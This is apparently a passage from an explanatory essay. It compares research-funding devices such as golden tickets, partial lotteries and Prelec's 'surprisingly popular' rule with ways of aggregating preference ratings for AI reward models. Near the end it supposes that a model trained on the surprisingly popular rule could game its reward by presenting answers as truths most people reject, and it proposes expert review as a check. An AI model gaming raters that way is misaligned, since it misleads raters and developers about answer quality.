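Some research foundations give a reviewer a "golden ticket", which guarantees funding for one application even if the other reviewers object. Golden tickets are meant to stop a single critic from blocking a bold project. Carson and colleagues cite a study by Jerrim and de Vries in which one negative review cut a well-rated proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to 25%. But the scientists in Carson and colleagues' own experiment gave low and high scores roughly equal weight. This weakens the case for golden tickets, although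 the experiment didn't test them directly.

Limiting how often preference raters can override the majority would cap the number of mistakes that overrides introduce. If raters could do so on one comparison in every hundred, they could change at most 1,000 labels in a dataset of 100,000. Anonymous raters don't face the embarrassment that a grant reviewer risks in front of colleagues by backing a hopeless project, so developers would need to check a sample of each rater's overrides and withdraw the privilege from those who waste it.

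### Drawing lots

Reviewers are bad at ranking good proposals, so some funders no longer ask them to. In a partial lottery, experts decide which proposals are good enough, and the funder chooses among those at random. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, introduced one in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000 (*More minority academics win funding in UK random grant trial*, Times Higher Education).

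Interim results on fairness have been favourable. Many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), and rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily. The British Academy extended the trial to a second programme in autumn 2024 and is analysing the results with two independent academics. Its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2026* (2026) still lists the lottery among the Academy's innovations. These results don't show whether the lottery funds more unusual research, or whether that research turns out better.

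In theory, a lottery should help an unusual proposal that reviewers consider sound but unexciting, but it can't help one they wrongly consider unsound, because that proposal never reaches the draw.

The same applies to AI answers. A developer could check which answers are correct, then pick the winner at random whenever both answers in a pair are correct. Over many pairs, this trains the reward model to score the two kinds of answer equally. Recording a tie would be simpler and would have the same effect without the noise. In the earlier example, the unusual answer would then keep its original 10% instead of falling to 1.2%.

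If correct answers are recorded as ties, a clear explanation and a muddled one earn the same reward. A developer could limit this by recording a tie only when raters are nearly evenly divided or when their only objection is to the method or the format. Using ties also requires a reliable check of correctness. If the same hurried raters do the checking, their tendency to undervalue unconventional answers will affect which answers qualify for a tie.

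### The surprisingly popular answer

All these rules depend on somebody recognizing the right answer, and none of them can distinguish a well-informed minority from a misguided one. In 2017 Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a rule that sometimes can. Each person says which answer they think is right and predicts what share of other people will choose each answer. The winner is the answer that gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted.

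Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because the city is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg usually realize that others may mistake Philadelphia for it, so they predict many yes votes. "No" therefore gets a larger share of the vote than people predicted on average, even when most people vote yes. Across several hundred questions, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

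Suppose 35% of preference raters choose a correct but unconventional answer and 65% choose its wrong rival. The first group predicts that 33% of raters will choose the correct answer, and the second group predicts 13%. The average prediction is

0.35 × 33% + 0.65 × 13% = 20%

The correct answer got 35% of the votes and the wrong one got 65%, but raters had expected a split of 20% to 80%. A majority vote therefore picks the wrong answer, while the surprisingly popular rule picks the correct one because it got more votes than raters expected. Adding raters helps under this rule but not under majority voting.

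The rule needs a fair number of raters. With five, chance alone typically moves the observed share by about 21 percentage points, which is more than the 15-point surprise. With 40, chance typically moves the share by about 7.5 points, so the surprise would usually be visible. Developers often collect only three to five labels for a pair, and collecting eight times as many would make sense only for a small set of important questions.

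The rule also fails when nobody knows the answer, or when those who know it don't realize that others will get it wrong. In the Monty Hall experiment, 13% of participants chose to switch, so the rule would have selected switching only if participants had expected fewer than 13% to do so. The rule can also select a false belief if it is more popular than people expect. If 10% of people think the Moon landings were faked and the average guess is 5%, the rule selects "faked" as the correct answer. Believers in a fringe theory often know the mainstream view well, just as people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania know that others will say Philadelphia.

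Training on this rule would create a new way to earn rewards dishonestly. A model could present each answer as a truth that most people refuse to accept. Raters would then predict little support for the answer, so it would count as surprisingly popular even if only a modest number of them were persuaded. Raters could also cheat by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win.

As with champions, the danger is smaller if a surprising result only leads to a closer review of the answer. A developer could ask 40 raters both questions about a few hundred difficult pairs, send the losing answers that were surprisingly popular to experts, and reward only those that the experts or a formal proof confirm. The model would then have no reason to sound contrarian, and the developer would learn how often the majority was wrong.
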